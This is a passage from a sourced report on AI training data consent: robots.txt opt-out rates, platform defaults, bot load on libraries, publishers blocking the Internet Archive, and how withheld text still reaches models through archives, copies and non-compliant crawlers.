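Te Hiku's refusal differs from a much more common situation, in which a language has many speakers but little text on the web. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, tried to measure that gap for 7,613 languages. They scored each language's vitality from its number of first-language speakers and how reliably parents pass it on to children. They scored its digitality from its presence in Common Crawl, Wikipedia, a network of language archives, and the datasets and models on Hugging Face. They subtracted vitality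 from digitality, so a negative result means the language has less online than its strength in daily life would suggest.

About 2,000 languages, or 27%, scored high on vitality and low on digitality. Khanna and Li call them "Invisible Giants" and find them concentrated in formerly colonised regions. Javanese, one of their examples, has more than 69 million speakers but little material on the platforms that matter most for training, while Icelandic, with about 320,000 speakers, has a disproportionately large presence.

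The imbalance is real, but the paper overstates it by describing all 2,000 languages as having millions of speakers and almost nothing online, when only about 400 languages have more than a million speakers. The categories are also crude, since they sort every language into high or low on each score. Khanna and Li say they divided the languages at the median, but 60% of them are rated high for vitality, which a median split can't produce.

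The study can't show how many of these communities are withholding anything, because a language whose speakers write a lot in private would get the same digitality score as one that nobody writes. Khanna and Li acknowledge that they may have missed heavy use on WhatsApp and similar services. They attribute the gap to governments and companies never having invested in these languages, and their remedies include agreed spelling, keyboards and spell-checkers.

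Those remedies would not give developers access to Te Hiku's recordings, which already exist but can be used only with permission. Only withheld material counts as avoidance, so a Javanese speaker who has no convenient way to publish is not avoiding anything. Withheld material probably explains a very small part of what models lack in the world's less-written languages. Both situations can occur in one language. Māori has public websites and a Wikipedia edition, as well as recordings that their guardians withhold.

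### Open collections under heavy traffic

Open research repositories, where universities post free copies of papers, attracted more crawlers partly because other papers were closed. In *Managing Access to Open Repositories in the Age of Generative AI*, Cancellieri, Klein and colleagues (2025) explain that training on copyrighted articles is legally uncertain, so many crawlers turned to openly licensed papers. Those papers are free and more reliable than most of the web. However, the repositories' servers were designed for human readers.

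A server can send out popular pages with little work because it keeps finished copies of them. A crawler collecting every page requests mainly pages that hardly anyone reads, which the server has to assemble afresh. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, found in 2025 that bots were responsible for 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic.

Weinberg's *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* describes how bot traffic affects a small collection. One institution normally had about 500 visits a day, but roughly once a month the number jumped to around 10,000. At another, bots pushed the server to full capacity shortly before 12:20. Staff restarted it, but it was overloaded again as soon as it came back at about 12:37. It recovered only when the bots left, by 12:55.

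Weinberg's evidence comes from a survey by the GLAM-E Lab, a research group that works with galleries, libraries, archives and museums. In April 2025 the lab sent a few questions to professional mailing lists, and 43 institutions in Europe, North America and Oceania replied. Thirty-nine had seen their traffic rise. Of those 39, 27 blamed bots and another seven thought bots might be part of the cause. Thirty-two of the 43 were taking measures to keep bots out.

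The survey question was about bots in general, so respondents inferred the link to AI from the bots' names and behaviour. Weinberg warns that working out the source of traffic is "more art than science", and that institutions that had problems with bots were more likely to answer. A few respondents saw bots regularly but had no trouble with them.

The Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR) surveyed its members in the same month. *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (Shearer and Walk, 2025) reports 66 responses, 44 of them from Europe, Canada and the United States and only two from Africa. More than 90% of respondents reported aggressive bots, often several times a week, and many had slowdowns or outages. The worst-affected institutions were probably more likely to answer this survey too. Together the two surveys are good evidence that the problem is widespread,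 but neither gives a reliable figure for how many collections have it.

### How the defences shut out other visitors

The obvious first step is a rule in robots.txt, but Weinberg's respondents said that many of the bots ignored it. The next is limiting how many requests one internet address can make, which fails when bots use hundreds of thousands of addresses and send only a few requests from each. Some institutions then block whole networks or countries. Others use a service such as Cloudflare that tries to distinguish people from programs, or make every visitor's browser complete a short calculation before a page loads. CCBot doesn't run scripts, so it would fail such a test.

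These defences can easily block the wrong visitors. A site can block CCBot by name, but a bot posing as an ordinary browser may still get in. Shearer and Walk found that the measures also obstructed human readers and harmless programs. COAR (2025) lists scholarly indexes and directories among the services that repositories had accidentally blocked. Amell (2025) cites a report that Cloudflare's blocking had stopped the Internet Archive from saving pages from MIT Press, a large publisher of open-access books.

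According to Cancellieri and colleagues, some managers block crawlers in general but exempt Googlebot and a few established research indexes. A new or small project has little chance of being exempted.

Bots continued to strain library sites in 2026. In January COAR published a website of countermeasures and said in its announcement, which Goldenberg-Hart forwarded in *Dealing with AI Bots*, that there was no "silver bullet". By September the American Library Association was receiving reports of bots flooding library catalogues with automated searches (Stroshane, *Bots Attacking & Scraping Library Catalogs*, 2026). In November Maimann reported in *University libraries are being swarmed by AI bots* (2026) that academic library sites were still slowing down or crashing.

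The largest follow-up is *Re:Commons*, an October 2026 white paper by McDonald, Currie and colleagues, which draws on interviews and workshops with 115 people from the cultural heritage sector. Participants were willing to share data with AI companies, but they put up firewalls because the traffic was unsustainable and they had no way to talk to whoever was sending it. *Re:Commons* argues that these firewalls are closing off collections that the institutions want to keep open.

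Most repositories in this group block crawlers to stay online, and their absence from AI training data is a side effect. They would block a student's badly written program for the same reason. Many of the institutions in Weinberg's survey were also reluctant to require a login, because their purpose is to make collections easy to use. If the traffic became manageable, much of this material could return to the crawls. That is much less likely for text that a publisher is trying to sell.

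### News sites and the Internet Archive

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine has saved dated copies of web pages since 1996. Anyone can use it to see what a page contained on a particular day, even if the owner has since changed or deleted it. Many news publishers now block its crawlers and give AI training as their reason.

The New York Times began blocking the Wayback Machine in late 2025, a move that the archive's director, Mark Graham, called a "hard block". According to Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive*, the newspaper told the journalism site Nieman Lab that the archive gave AI companies, among others, unauthorised access to the newspaper's articles. A publisher may see little point in blocking GPTBot or putting up a paywall if an AI company can collect the same articles from the archive for free.

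Local papers have followed. *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) found that major American chains, including McClatchy, Advance Local and Tribune Publishing, were restricting the archive's bots. An earlier Nieman Lab count, quoted in Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, found 241 news sites doing so. The two counts covered different sets of sites, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth. Both also reflect fewer separate decisions than sites, because one chain can block the archive from dozens of papers at once, as USA Today's parent company appears to have done.

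The publishers' worry has some basis. *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*, published by The Next Web, notes that a 2023 Washington Post analysis found data from the Internet Archive in major AI training sets. This shows that archived pages can end up in training text, but not that any company used the archive to get around a block. Techdirt's article argues that publishers are giving up the historical record over something that might happen. Graham, quoted in the Internet Archive's *FAQ Publishers Blocking the Wayback Machine*, responds that the archive limits the rate of requests and watches for new patterns of scraping.

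The damage to the record depends on how a publisher blocks the archive. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reported that The Guardian still lets the crawler in but keeps its articles out of the archive's public interface and API. The copies still exist, so The Guardian could make them visible again. If a publisher turns the crawler away, the archive has no copy.

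Lost captures matter because web pages don't last. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of the pages it sampled from 2013 were no longer available a decade later. Publishers' own archives usually hold the latest version of an article, so a reader may be unable to tell what an editor changed after publication. Local papers are the most exposed, because many have closed in recent years and their websites can disappear when they do. If the archive had no access while a paper was running, nobody can save its pages once the site is gone.

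## How many sites refuse AI training, and who decides?

Published estimates of how much of the web refuses AI training range from under 1% to more than half. Most are sound, but they measure different things: sites or tokens, famous sites or all sites, robots.txt files or legal terms.

### The audit of 2024

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) was the first large count of sites that refuse AI training. It covered about 14,000 domains in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three open corpora made from Common Crawl. Nearly 4,000 were the domains that supplied the most tokens, and the team drew the other 10,000 at random from the ten million domains that all three corpora share. They used the Wayback Machine to trace how each site's robots.txt and terms of service changed between January 2016 and April 2024.

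A domain counted as restricted if its robots.txt closed the whole site to at least one crawler from a group of seven organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Common Crawl. Restricted domains accounted for about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, with C4 at about 28%. Terms of service restricted about 45% of C4.

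The gap between 5% and 28% arises because large sites restrict more often than small ones. Restrictive files appeared on 38.4% of the 100 largest domains, 26.5% of the 2,000 largest and 3.4% of the random sample. A corpus also contains a lot of text from small sites, which lowers the overall share. If the largest sources supply a tenth of a corpus and restrict 28% of their text, while everyone else restricts 3%, then 5.5% of the corpus is restricted (2.8% + 2.7%).

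The 45% is high because many terms of service forbid all automated collection. Terms that mention generative AI became common only in 2024. Most crawlers never check terms of service. The figure for C4 has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. It estimates how much text is covered by legal terms that a developer might have to worry about, but it is weak evidence of how many site owners have thought about AI.

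A site that restricted AI crawlers did not necessarily restrict all of them. Among C4's largest sources, restrictions on OpenAI's crawlers covered 25.9% of the tokens, compared with 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta's. Longpre and colleagues suspect that many site owners did not know all the crawlers' names. On 4.5% of sites, the robots.txt file refused two crawler names that Anthropic does not recognise as its own but omitted ClaudeBot, the one it uses.

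The audit forecast a further rise by April 2025, but some large sites were already lifting restrictions. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) followed about 40,000 consistently popular sites and found that 484 removed restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many of these sites belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI.

### Three million sites in five countries

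The most complete count dates from October 2026. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) visited every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain that Common Crawl had recorded between July and September, and 3,445,751 responded. A site counted as opting out if its robots.txt barred a named AI crawler from the whole site, or if it carried another explicit signal such as the line `Content-Signal: ai-train=no`. A rule against all crawlers did not count, because it does not mention AI.

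Only 45,837 sites opted out, or 1.3%. The rate was lowest in Germany, at 0.70%, and highest in the Czech Republic, at 3.82%.

Lawenda then worked out who had written each signal by matching the robots.txt files against known templates. Shop platforms and hosting companies generate these files from templates, so the same text appears on thousands of sites. The matching separated opt-outs that a company sets by default from those that a site owner has to switch on. Defaults accounted for 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list, 71% on the Slovak one and 15% to 20% on the other three. When a platform or hosting provider sets the opt-out for the sites it serves, Lawenda calls this delegated consent.

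Owners rarely change what they are given, whichever way the company has set it:

| Company and sites | What the owner must do to opt out | Share of sites with the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, Polish shops | Nothing | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops | Nothing | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt, all five countries | Switch it on | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace, all five countries | Switch it on | 0.19% |

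One company can quickly change a country's refusal rate. The default template of Shoptet, an online shop platform, allows search engines but refuses AI training. In archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops, the refusal line appeared on 23 between mid-August and mid-September 2026, which suggests a single software release. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%. A July count would probably have found both rates much closer to Germany's.

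A platform also decides for its customers when it writes no opt-out. This leaves all their sites open to AI crawlers, though the owners made no decision.

Some of the remaining opt-outs are not personal choices either. In Germany, 58% came from files that matched no template and no other site's file, but across the five countries, 43% of such files looked machine-generated. After Lawenda removed trivial differences between files, only 0.23% to 0.44% of sites had a unique file with an opt-out.

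Under EU law, developers may copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use, and the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect such reservations. Lawenda notes that courts have not settled whether a platform's default counts as the rightholder's decision. If it doesn't, most of the Czech and Slovak refusals could lose their legal force.

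It is also doubtful that these opt-outs have much practical effect. About 81% of the Czech opt-outs and 75% of the Slovak ones use the `Content-Signal` line, which Cloudflare introduced in 2025. In July 2026 Google's John Mueller said the line had "no effects whatsoever for any crawler or LLM" (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026). Mueller knew of no crawler that used it.

### Why a crawl-based list undercounts refusal

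Lawenda's lists came from Common Crawl. Its crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, so sites that block it rarely appear on the lists. A count of refusals based on such a list therefore misses some of the sites that refuse.

Slovakia made it possible to measure the loss, because its registry publishes every registered domain. Lawenda drew 10,000 of the 493,505 at random, and 7,787 answered:

| Slovak sites | Number | Opt-outs naming CCBot | Other opt-outs | All opt-outs |
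|---|---|---|---|---|
| On Common Crawl's list | 2,010 | 0.35% | 2.59% | 2.94% |
| Not on the list | 5,777 | 2.75% | 2.03% | 4.78% |

To get the rate for the whole sample, weight each group by its size:

(2,010 × 2.94% + 5,777 × 4.78%) ÷ 7,787 = (59 + 276) ÷ 7,787 = 4.30%

Someone working from the Common Crawl list would have reported a rate of 2.94%, which is 1.36 percentage points, or about a third, below the true rate. The shortfall comes from sites that block CCBot. Opt-outs that do not name CCBot were about as common on the list as off it, and the small difference could easily be chance.

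The list also overstates the share of opt-outs that come from company defaults, which was 71% on the full Slovak list but only 30% in the registry sample. Shoptet's default does not block CCBot, so its shops stay on the list. Cloudflare's managed robots.txt does block it, and 46 of the 47 sampled sites that used it were missing from the list. The 78% for the Czech Republic is therefore probably too high for the whole Czech web.

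No other registry in the study publishes its domains, so the size of the error elsewhere is unknown. The audit by Longpre and colleagues largely avoided this error, even though its corpora came from Common Crawl. Those crawls ended by June 2023, before OpenAI announced GPTBot, and the team checked what the same domains did afterwards.

Neither study could detect sites that block crawlers without changing robots.txt. These sites recognise a crawler and decline to send it the page. Liu and colleagues tested for this in October 2024 by visiting the 10,000 most popular sites twice, once as an ordinary browser and once under the names of Anthropic's crawlers. About 14% (1,433 sites) blocked the crawlers. Only 35 of those also named the same crawlers in robots.txt, so a survey of robots.txt files would have missed nearly all of them.

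### Why popular sites refuse more often

In the five countries Lawenda studied, sites on a widely used popularity ranking opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked sites. Of the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, 31.3% opted out, compared with 0.70% of all the German sites on the list.

Popular sites are more likely to make money from their content. In the 2024 audit, half of the 2,000 largest domains were news sites or periodicals, compared with 5% of the random sample. A quarter of the largest domains had a paywall, compared with 2% of the random sample, and more than half carried advertisements, compared with 5%. If a chatbot answers a question from a newspaper's reporting, the newspaper may lose a reader, an advertising sale or a subscriber. A plumber loses nothing if a chatbot uses information from their website, and may be glad if it recommends the business.

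Large organisations also have staff who follow the subject and can edit the file. Popularity is only a rough measure of resources, though, and Lawenda's data cannot distinguish owners who want to be found from owners who don't know they have a choice.

Most of the published percentages are consistent once we account for these differences. Another figure comes from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, reports that 17% of the sites Cloudflare serves block AI training.

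| Figure | What it is a share of | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70% to 3.82% | Sites on Common Crawl's lists for five countries (Lawenda) | October 2026 |
| 3.4% | Random domains found in three corpora (Longpre and colleagues) | April 2024 |
| 4.30% | Registered Slovak sites that answered (Lawenda) | October 2026 |
| 5% to 7% | Tokens in the three corpora (Longpre and colleagues) | April 2024 |
| 12% to 14% | About 2,500 of the most consistently popular sites (Liu and colleagues) | 2024 |
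| 17% | Sites that use Cloudflare (Rijo) | September 2026 |
| 26.5% | The 2,000 largest sources of tokens (Longpre and colleagues) | April 2024 |
| 48% | Leading news sites in ten countries, blocking OpenAI only (cited by Lawenda) | End of 2023 |

Cloudflare's 17% may be higher than Lawenda's rates because Cloudflare can block a crawler in its own network, which leaves no trace in the files Lawenda collected. Cloudflare's customers may also differ from other site owners.

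The figure for ordinary sites, a few per cent, is the best guide to how many small forums and personal sites refuse AI training. A developer deciding how much text to give up needs the share of tokens that come from sites that refuse. The figures for news sites apply to one industry, but people often quote them as if they applied to the whole web.

### What artists know and can change

Few owners use the settings they have, which could mean that they don't mind AI training or that they don't know how to refuse it. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online. Most were professionals, and 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Of those who hadn't heard of it but understood it after reading a short explanation, three quarters said they would probably use it. However, 77% of all those who hadn't heard of it did not expect AI companies to comply.

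Of the 38 artists who had a personal website and already knew of robots.txt, 27 had not used it, most often because they did not know how. Nine had no control over the file.

The sample probably overstates how strongly artists feel. The team recruited through artists' own networks, and a large majority of participants had already acted against AI. Many used Glaze, an artwork-protection tool that one of the researchers helped create. Over half lived in North America.

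The team therefore also studied artists' personal websites, collecting 1,182 from the directories of two American artists' associations and opening accounts with the eight most popular hosts. Only the paid version of Wix let a customer edit robots.txt directly, and none of the artists on it had done so. The researchers themselves found its editing page confusing. ArtStation, a portfolio site that hosted about a fifth of the artists, did not let them change the file. Carbonmade refused GPTBot and CCBot for all its customers.

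Squarespace offered a single switch to refuse AI crawlers, and 49 of the 293 artists in the sample who used Squarespace (17%) had turned it on. In Lawenda's study, the switch was on at 0.19% of Squarespace sites. The two groups also differ in country and year, but a difference this large suggests that people who feel threatened by AI are far more likely to look for the setting. Still, five out of six of these artists had left it off, although most artists surveyed said they wanted to refuse, so a low opt-out rate is weak evidence that site owners consent.

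### Cloudflare's settings in 2026

Cloudflare can block crawlers in its own network and can also write a site's robots.txt. Since July 2025 it has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers, including owners who would never have looked for the option.

In July 2026 Cloudflare sorted AI crawlers into three groups: search, training and agents that act on a user's behalf. Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare’s AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot* that Cloudflare also planned defaults for 15 September that could have blocked Googlebot from sites that refused training. Google uses Googlebot to collect pages for both search and AI, so a site that blocked it would have risked disappearing from Google's results. Very few owners want that, and according to Rijo, under 1% of Cloudflare's sites block search crawlers.

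Cloudflare dropped the plan in September. Its new setting, Disallow AI Training, lets such mixed crawlers collect pages for search and states the site's objection to training in robots.txt. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, notes that Google and Apple already honoured such opt-outs, while Microsoft's Bing did not yet support them. Existing blocks on training also became robots.txt rules. A stricter setting, Block, is still available, but Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, warns that it also keeps Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's crawlers from collecting pages for search.

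Cloudflare now makes some of these decisions itself. Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* that since August Cloudflare has been able to rewrite robots.txt from a customer's settings on every plan, and that sites with advertisements refuse AI training by default. Manic (2026) points out in *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point* that the three settings cannot express a separate policy for each crawler. An owner therefore cannot use them to allow training by one company but not another.

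If this default lasts as well as those of IdoSell and Shoptet, many advertising-funded sites will refuse training without their owners choosing to. Lawenda's October crawl found Cloudflare's managed file on at most 2.09% of the sites it crawled in the five countries, so the change had either reached few of them or taken a form the study's method did not detect.

### The shared signal

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each promised to honour a single robots.txt instruction against AI training. Kevin Kelley, the Anthropic engineer who wrote the specification, said the same day that Anthropic had begun to build support for it, as described by Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. Until then an owner had to name each company's crawler and keep up with new ones. The harmonium forum could now write:

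```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /rules.html
```

The first line names a use of the text instead of the usual crawler. The other two lines work normally, so the forum refuses training on everything except its rules page.

The companies will start at different times and read the instruction differently:

| Company | Start | What a refusal covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training. A separate setting covers the use of pages in AI answers. |
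| Google | Early 2027 | Training of Gemini models, and the use of pages from Google's index in answers by the Gemini app |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Training of its general-purpose generative models |
| Anthropic | No date | Training |

A site that refuses AI training by Google also gives up appearing in the Gemini app's answers. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, found no documented way to refuse training and still appear in those answers. A separate setting controls the AI summaries in Google's ordinary search results, and Google says it has no effect on training.

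A site expresses no preference about training if its file lacks the new group, even if the file has a general rule for all crawlers. The forum's older rule against GPTBot still works, and OpenAI promises in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* to keep respecting such rules. OpenAI has not explained what it will do if the old rule and the new one conflict.

Microsoft currently treats two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as limits on AI use, but will stop doing so on 1 March 2027. From then on, pages without a new preference will be available for AI answers, so an owner who does nothing can lose protection. An owner who converts only a few pages before that date can lose protection on the rest early, because once Microsoft finds a new preference anywhere on a site, it ignores the old tags on all the other pages.

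The signal applies to how a company uses a page after fetching it. It will not reduce traffic, so it will not help a library whose servers are failing under the load. If a site replaced its block on CCBot with the new instruction, Common Crawl could collect its pages again, and anyone training on the archive would have to check the site's preference separately.

Support is voluntary, and developers outside the four companies have not promised it. The signal also will not remove anything from models that have already learned from a site. Kelley's document is an individual proposal that expires in May 2027 unless someone renews it.

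The instruction also has to go in robots.txt, which most of the artists in Liu's study could not edit. For artists on ArtStation, only the company can add it, and its decision would apply to everyone whose work it hosts.

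## How much withheld text reaches models anyway?

A refusal in robots.txt covers future visits to one website. The site's text may already be in an archive, on another site or in a collection that a developer has bought. Nobody has measured how much text reaches models by all these routes, and developers disclose too little for anyone to do so now. Researchers, journalists and courts have each examined some of the routes.

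### Pages collected before the refusal

Common Crawl checks a site's robots.txt when its crawler visits, and it keeps earlier captures even if the owner later changes the file. Some of its data goes back to 2008 (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025, *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*). Suppose the harmonium forum opened in 2012 and refused CCBot in 2024. A developer who downloads the whole archive could still get threads from the first twelve years, unless they check the forum's current robots.txt and remove those threads.

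Cui, Zha and colleagues, in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, tested whether trained models had memorised text from sites that refuse AI crawlers. They started with 91 English-language sites that barred the crawlers of several AI companies. From the local newspapers, magazines and similar sites among them, they picked sentences that a Google search found almost nowhere else. They gave each model one sentence and asked for the next. If the answer scored at least 0.83 for word overlap with the real next sentence, where 1 is an exact copy, they concluded that the model had memorised it.

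They tested six models on 1,796 sentences published before 10 May 2023:

| Model | Sentences reproduced | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 112 | 6.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 95 | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65 | 3.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45 | 2.5% |
| Command R | 33 | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26 | 1.4% |

The results for Gemma and Llama are more convincing. Their developers publish the models themselves, so the team could control which words they produced, and it blocked only words that did not appear in the article. This method produced no false matches on a model with known training text. The other four models run on their owners' servers. For those, the team listed words from the correct sentence in the prompt and told the model to use them, which makes close matches by chance much more likely.

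The matches that Cui and colleagues present as possible violations of robots.txt may come from text that the companies collected years before anyone objected. OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, after all these sentences had appeared, so no site could have refused it by name when publishing them. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, also reproduced 12 of 978 older sentences. Models are also trained on many pages that they can't reproduce, so a low rate of reproduction doesn't mean that little of the text was in the training data.

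### Refusals that leave a way in

Cui and colleagues found 1,583 domains, including the academic publisher Elsevier's, that completely barred OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, but gave full access to Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. OpenAI, or anyone else, could get those pages from Common Crawl without crawling the sites themselves.

In the five countries that Lawenda studied, only 18% to 53% of the sites that opted out by naming crawlers blocked CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. Those figures come from the lists that undercount such blocks. In the random sample of Slovak domains, about half of all opt-outs named CCBot (roughly 166 of 335), but the other half still left Common Crawl free to collect the site.

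Other owners state their refusal in legal terms that crawlers don't read. Cui and colleagues examined 98 sites whose policies forbid AI training. None blocked every AI crawler on the team's list, and 18 allowed all of those crawlers. FineWeb, a large open corpus made from Common Crawl, contained 197,151 pages from 75 sites with such policies. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) also examined the 50 domains that supplied the most images to a captioned-image collection, and found that about 60% of the images from those domains came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping.

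### Republished text

A newspaper can remove its own pages from a corpus but not the copies other people have made. Fan and colleagues measured this effect in FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb filtered for educational text. They removed every site that refused major AI crawlers in January 2025, which took out 8% of the corpus's tokens. They then searched the rest for text that also appeared on three of the removed sites.

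Their test looks for a shared run of 50 words or word-pieces (the paper doesn't specify which). If it uses words, a 300-word post about bellows contains 251 such runs: words 1 to 50, words 2 to 51, and so on. Another page matches if it contains any of them. A copy of the post with one word changed in the middle would still match, but changing every fiftieth word, six in all, would prevent a match.

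| Source of the text | Matching documents before removal | After removal | Share of the original rate that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.354% | 0.267% | 75% |
| Medical Xpress, a health news site | 0.702% | 0.637% | 91% |
| Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | 0.539% | 0.348% | 65% |

For the New York Times, the share of documents that matched fell by only a quarter after the newspaper's own pages were removed. The number of matching documents fell a little more, because the corpus also shrank. Before the removal, 354 of every 100,000 documents matched. If the number of documents fell by 8%, as the number of tokens did, about 246 of the remaining 92,000 would match, about 30% fewer than before.

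The researchers read some of the matches and found that many of the Times matches were republished text. One personal website had copied an article about a quantum computing laboratory, and a British entertainment site had quoted a long passage from an opinion piece. Newspapers and corpus builders can't easily catch such copies, because the sites that host them don't refuse crawlers.

Some matches came from shared sources rather than leaks. A Wikiquote page matched Stack Exchange because both quoted Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Medical Xpress matched other sites because it republishes press releases and agency reports that they also carry, which probably explains why its rate hardly changed.

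The test also misses paraphrases, translations and quotations shorter than 50 words, any of which could pass on an article's facts. It doesn't measure what share of the Times's articles survived, because a hundred matching documents could be copies of a hundred articles or of one popular article. The result is good evidence that removing a famous newspaper's website leaves much of its copied text behind, but it can't be used to calculate what percentage of the newspaper models still see.

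Fan and colleagues suspect that their models' test scores hardly changed when trained without news sites partly because other sites republish the news. Text from a small forum is much less likely to reach models this way, since hundreds of sites may quote a report in the Times, but the post about bellows may have no copies anywhere.

### Posts on other people's servers

When a fediverse server refuses a crawler, its refusal does not cover copies of its posts on other servers. As a rough example, suppose ten other servers show a public copy of a post, and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing the crawler. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the crawler can collect the post from at least one of them about 89% of the time.

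A company can also receive posts without crawling. If someone on Threads, which Meta owns, follows an artist on another server, the network delivers the artist's posts to Meta. *Protecting artists on the fediverse* raises the possibility that a company could train on posts it receives this way, but gives no evidence that one has.

### Do crawlers obey robots.txt?

Liu and colleagues built two small websites to test which crawlers obey robots.txt. One site's file disallowed all crawlers with a general rule, and the other's disallowed each AI crawler by name. Nine AI crawlers visited between September 2024 and March 2025 without prompting from the researchers. Seven obeyed, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched the file and then collected the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when somebody asks ChatGPT a question,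 visited once and did not fetch the file.

The team also asked AI assistants to open the sites. The assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products read robots.txt and stayed out. The team then tested 23 crawlers that outside companies ran for apps in ChatGPT's store. Twenty never requested the file, and only one fetched and obeyed it.

Another experiment tracked 130 self-identified bots that visited the website of the researchers' institution. Over 40 days, the researchers changed the rules in robots.txt and recorded what the bots did. The bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

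The highest figures for how often AI bots violate robots.txt come from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI companies for access. According to Digiday, TollBit found that 30% of AI bot scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 violated explicit robots.txt rules. For ChatGPT-User, the figure was 42%.

These results differ partly because TollBit counted visits while Liu and colleagues counted crawlers. A single crawler that ignores the rules and visits constantly can account for a large share of the visits. The studies also mix crawlers that gather training text with programs that fetch a page to answer a question. PPC Land reports that OpenAI and Perplexity, an AI search company, say robots.txt may not apply when a user has asked for the page, while Anthropic promises that all three of its bots will respect the file.

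A bot's behaviour can also change. ChatGPT-User stayed out when Liu and colleagues asked it to visit forbidden pages in November 2024, but Cui and colleagues recorded it fetching such pages from their own server. PPC Land also warns that TollBit's method can make new bots look more compliant than they are, because few sites have named them in robots.txt and they therefore have few explicit rules to break.

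All of these tests miss scrapers that pose as ordinary browsers, so the true rate of disobedience is probably higher. The test by Liu and colleagues is the most relevant to large companies' training crawlers, and most of those crawlers obeyed. Those companies probably get more withheld text from old captures and republished copies than from direct disobedience.

Pages fetched to answer questions can also end up in training data. Liu and colleagues note that this could happen if a company trains on its users' conversations, since the text of the page may be part of the conversation. The same could happen if a member of a private forum pastes a thread into a chatbot for a summary.

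### The list attributed to Meta

In 2025, Drop Site News' *A New List Reveals Top Websites Meta Is Scraping of Copyrighted Content* reported whistleblowers' claims that Meta had scraped about six million sites in all to train its models, and that its scrapers ignored robots.txt. The whistleblowers gave the outlet a list of roughly 100,000 web addresses, which they said came from a query run on a Meta database. The outlet reformatted the list to protect its sources. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the list "bogus."

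People on the fediverse searched the list for their own servers. We Distribute's *Is Meta Scraping the Fediverse for AI?* reports 46 addresses containing "Mastodon", 46 containing "PeerTube" and six containing "Lemmy". Most fediverse servers don't have their software's name in their address, so the search probably missed many. Servers on the list may also hold copies of posts from servers that aren't on it.

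No outside party has publicly confirmed that the list is genuine. Even if it is, it doesn't include the robots.txt rules that applied when Meta visited, so it can't show by itself that any listed site had a rule against Meta's crawler. The claim that Meta ignored such rules therefore depends on the whistleblowers' account. Liu and colleagues saw Meta's training crawler obey robots.txt on their two sites, but that is weak evidence of how it treated six million others.

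The purpose of the visits is also uncertain. According to Drop Site News, employees said that Meta trained on every listed address. But Liu and colleagues found that Meta used the same crawler names for collecting training text and for fetching pages that users had asked about, so a fediverse server owner who finds one of those names in the logs can't tell why Meta visited. We Distribute answers the question in its headline with "almost definitely", which is more confident than this evidence allows. Meta has probably collected some public fediverse posts, since they are on the open web, but nobody has established how many or whether it broke the servers' rules to do so.

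### Paywalled articles in Common Crawl

Some paywalls work only in the reader's browser. The newspaper's server sends everyone the full article, along with a script that hides the text from people who haven't subscribed. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, doesn't run scripts, so it gets the full text. In November 2025 the journalist Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that Common Crawl had collected articles from major news sites this way.

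Reisner also reported that several publishers had asked Common Crawl to delete their articles. The organisation told them it was complying, but Reisner found no sign that anyone had altered the archive's files since 2016. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, said that the file format was not designed for deletions.

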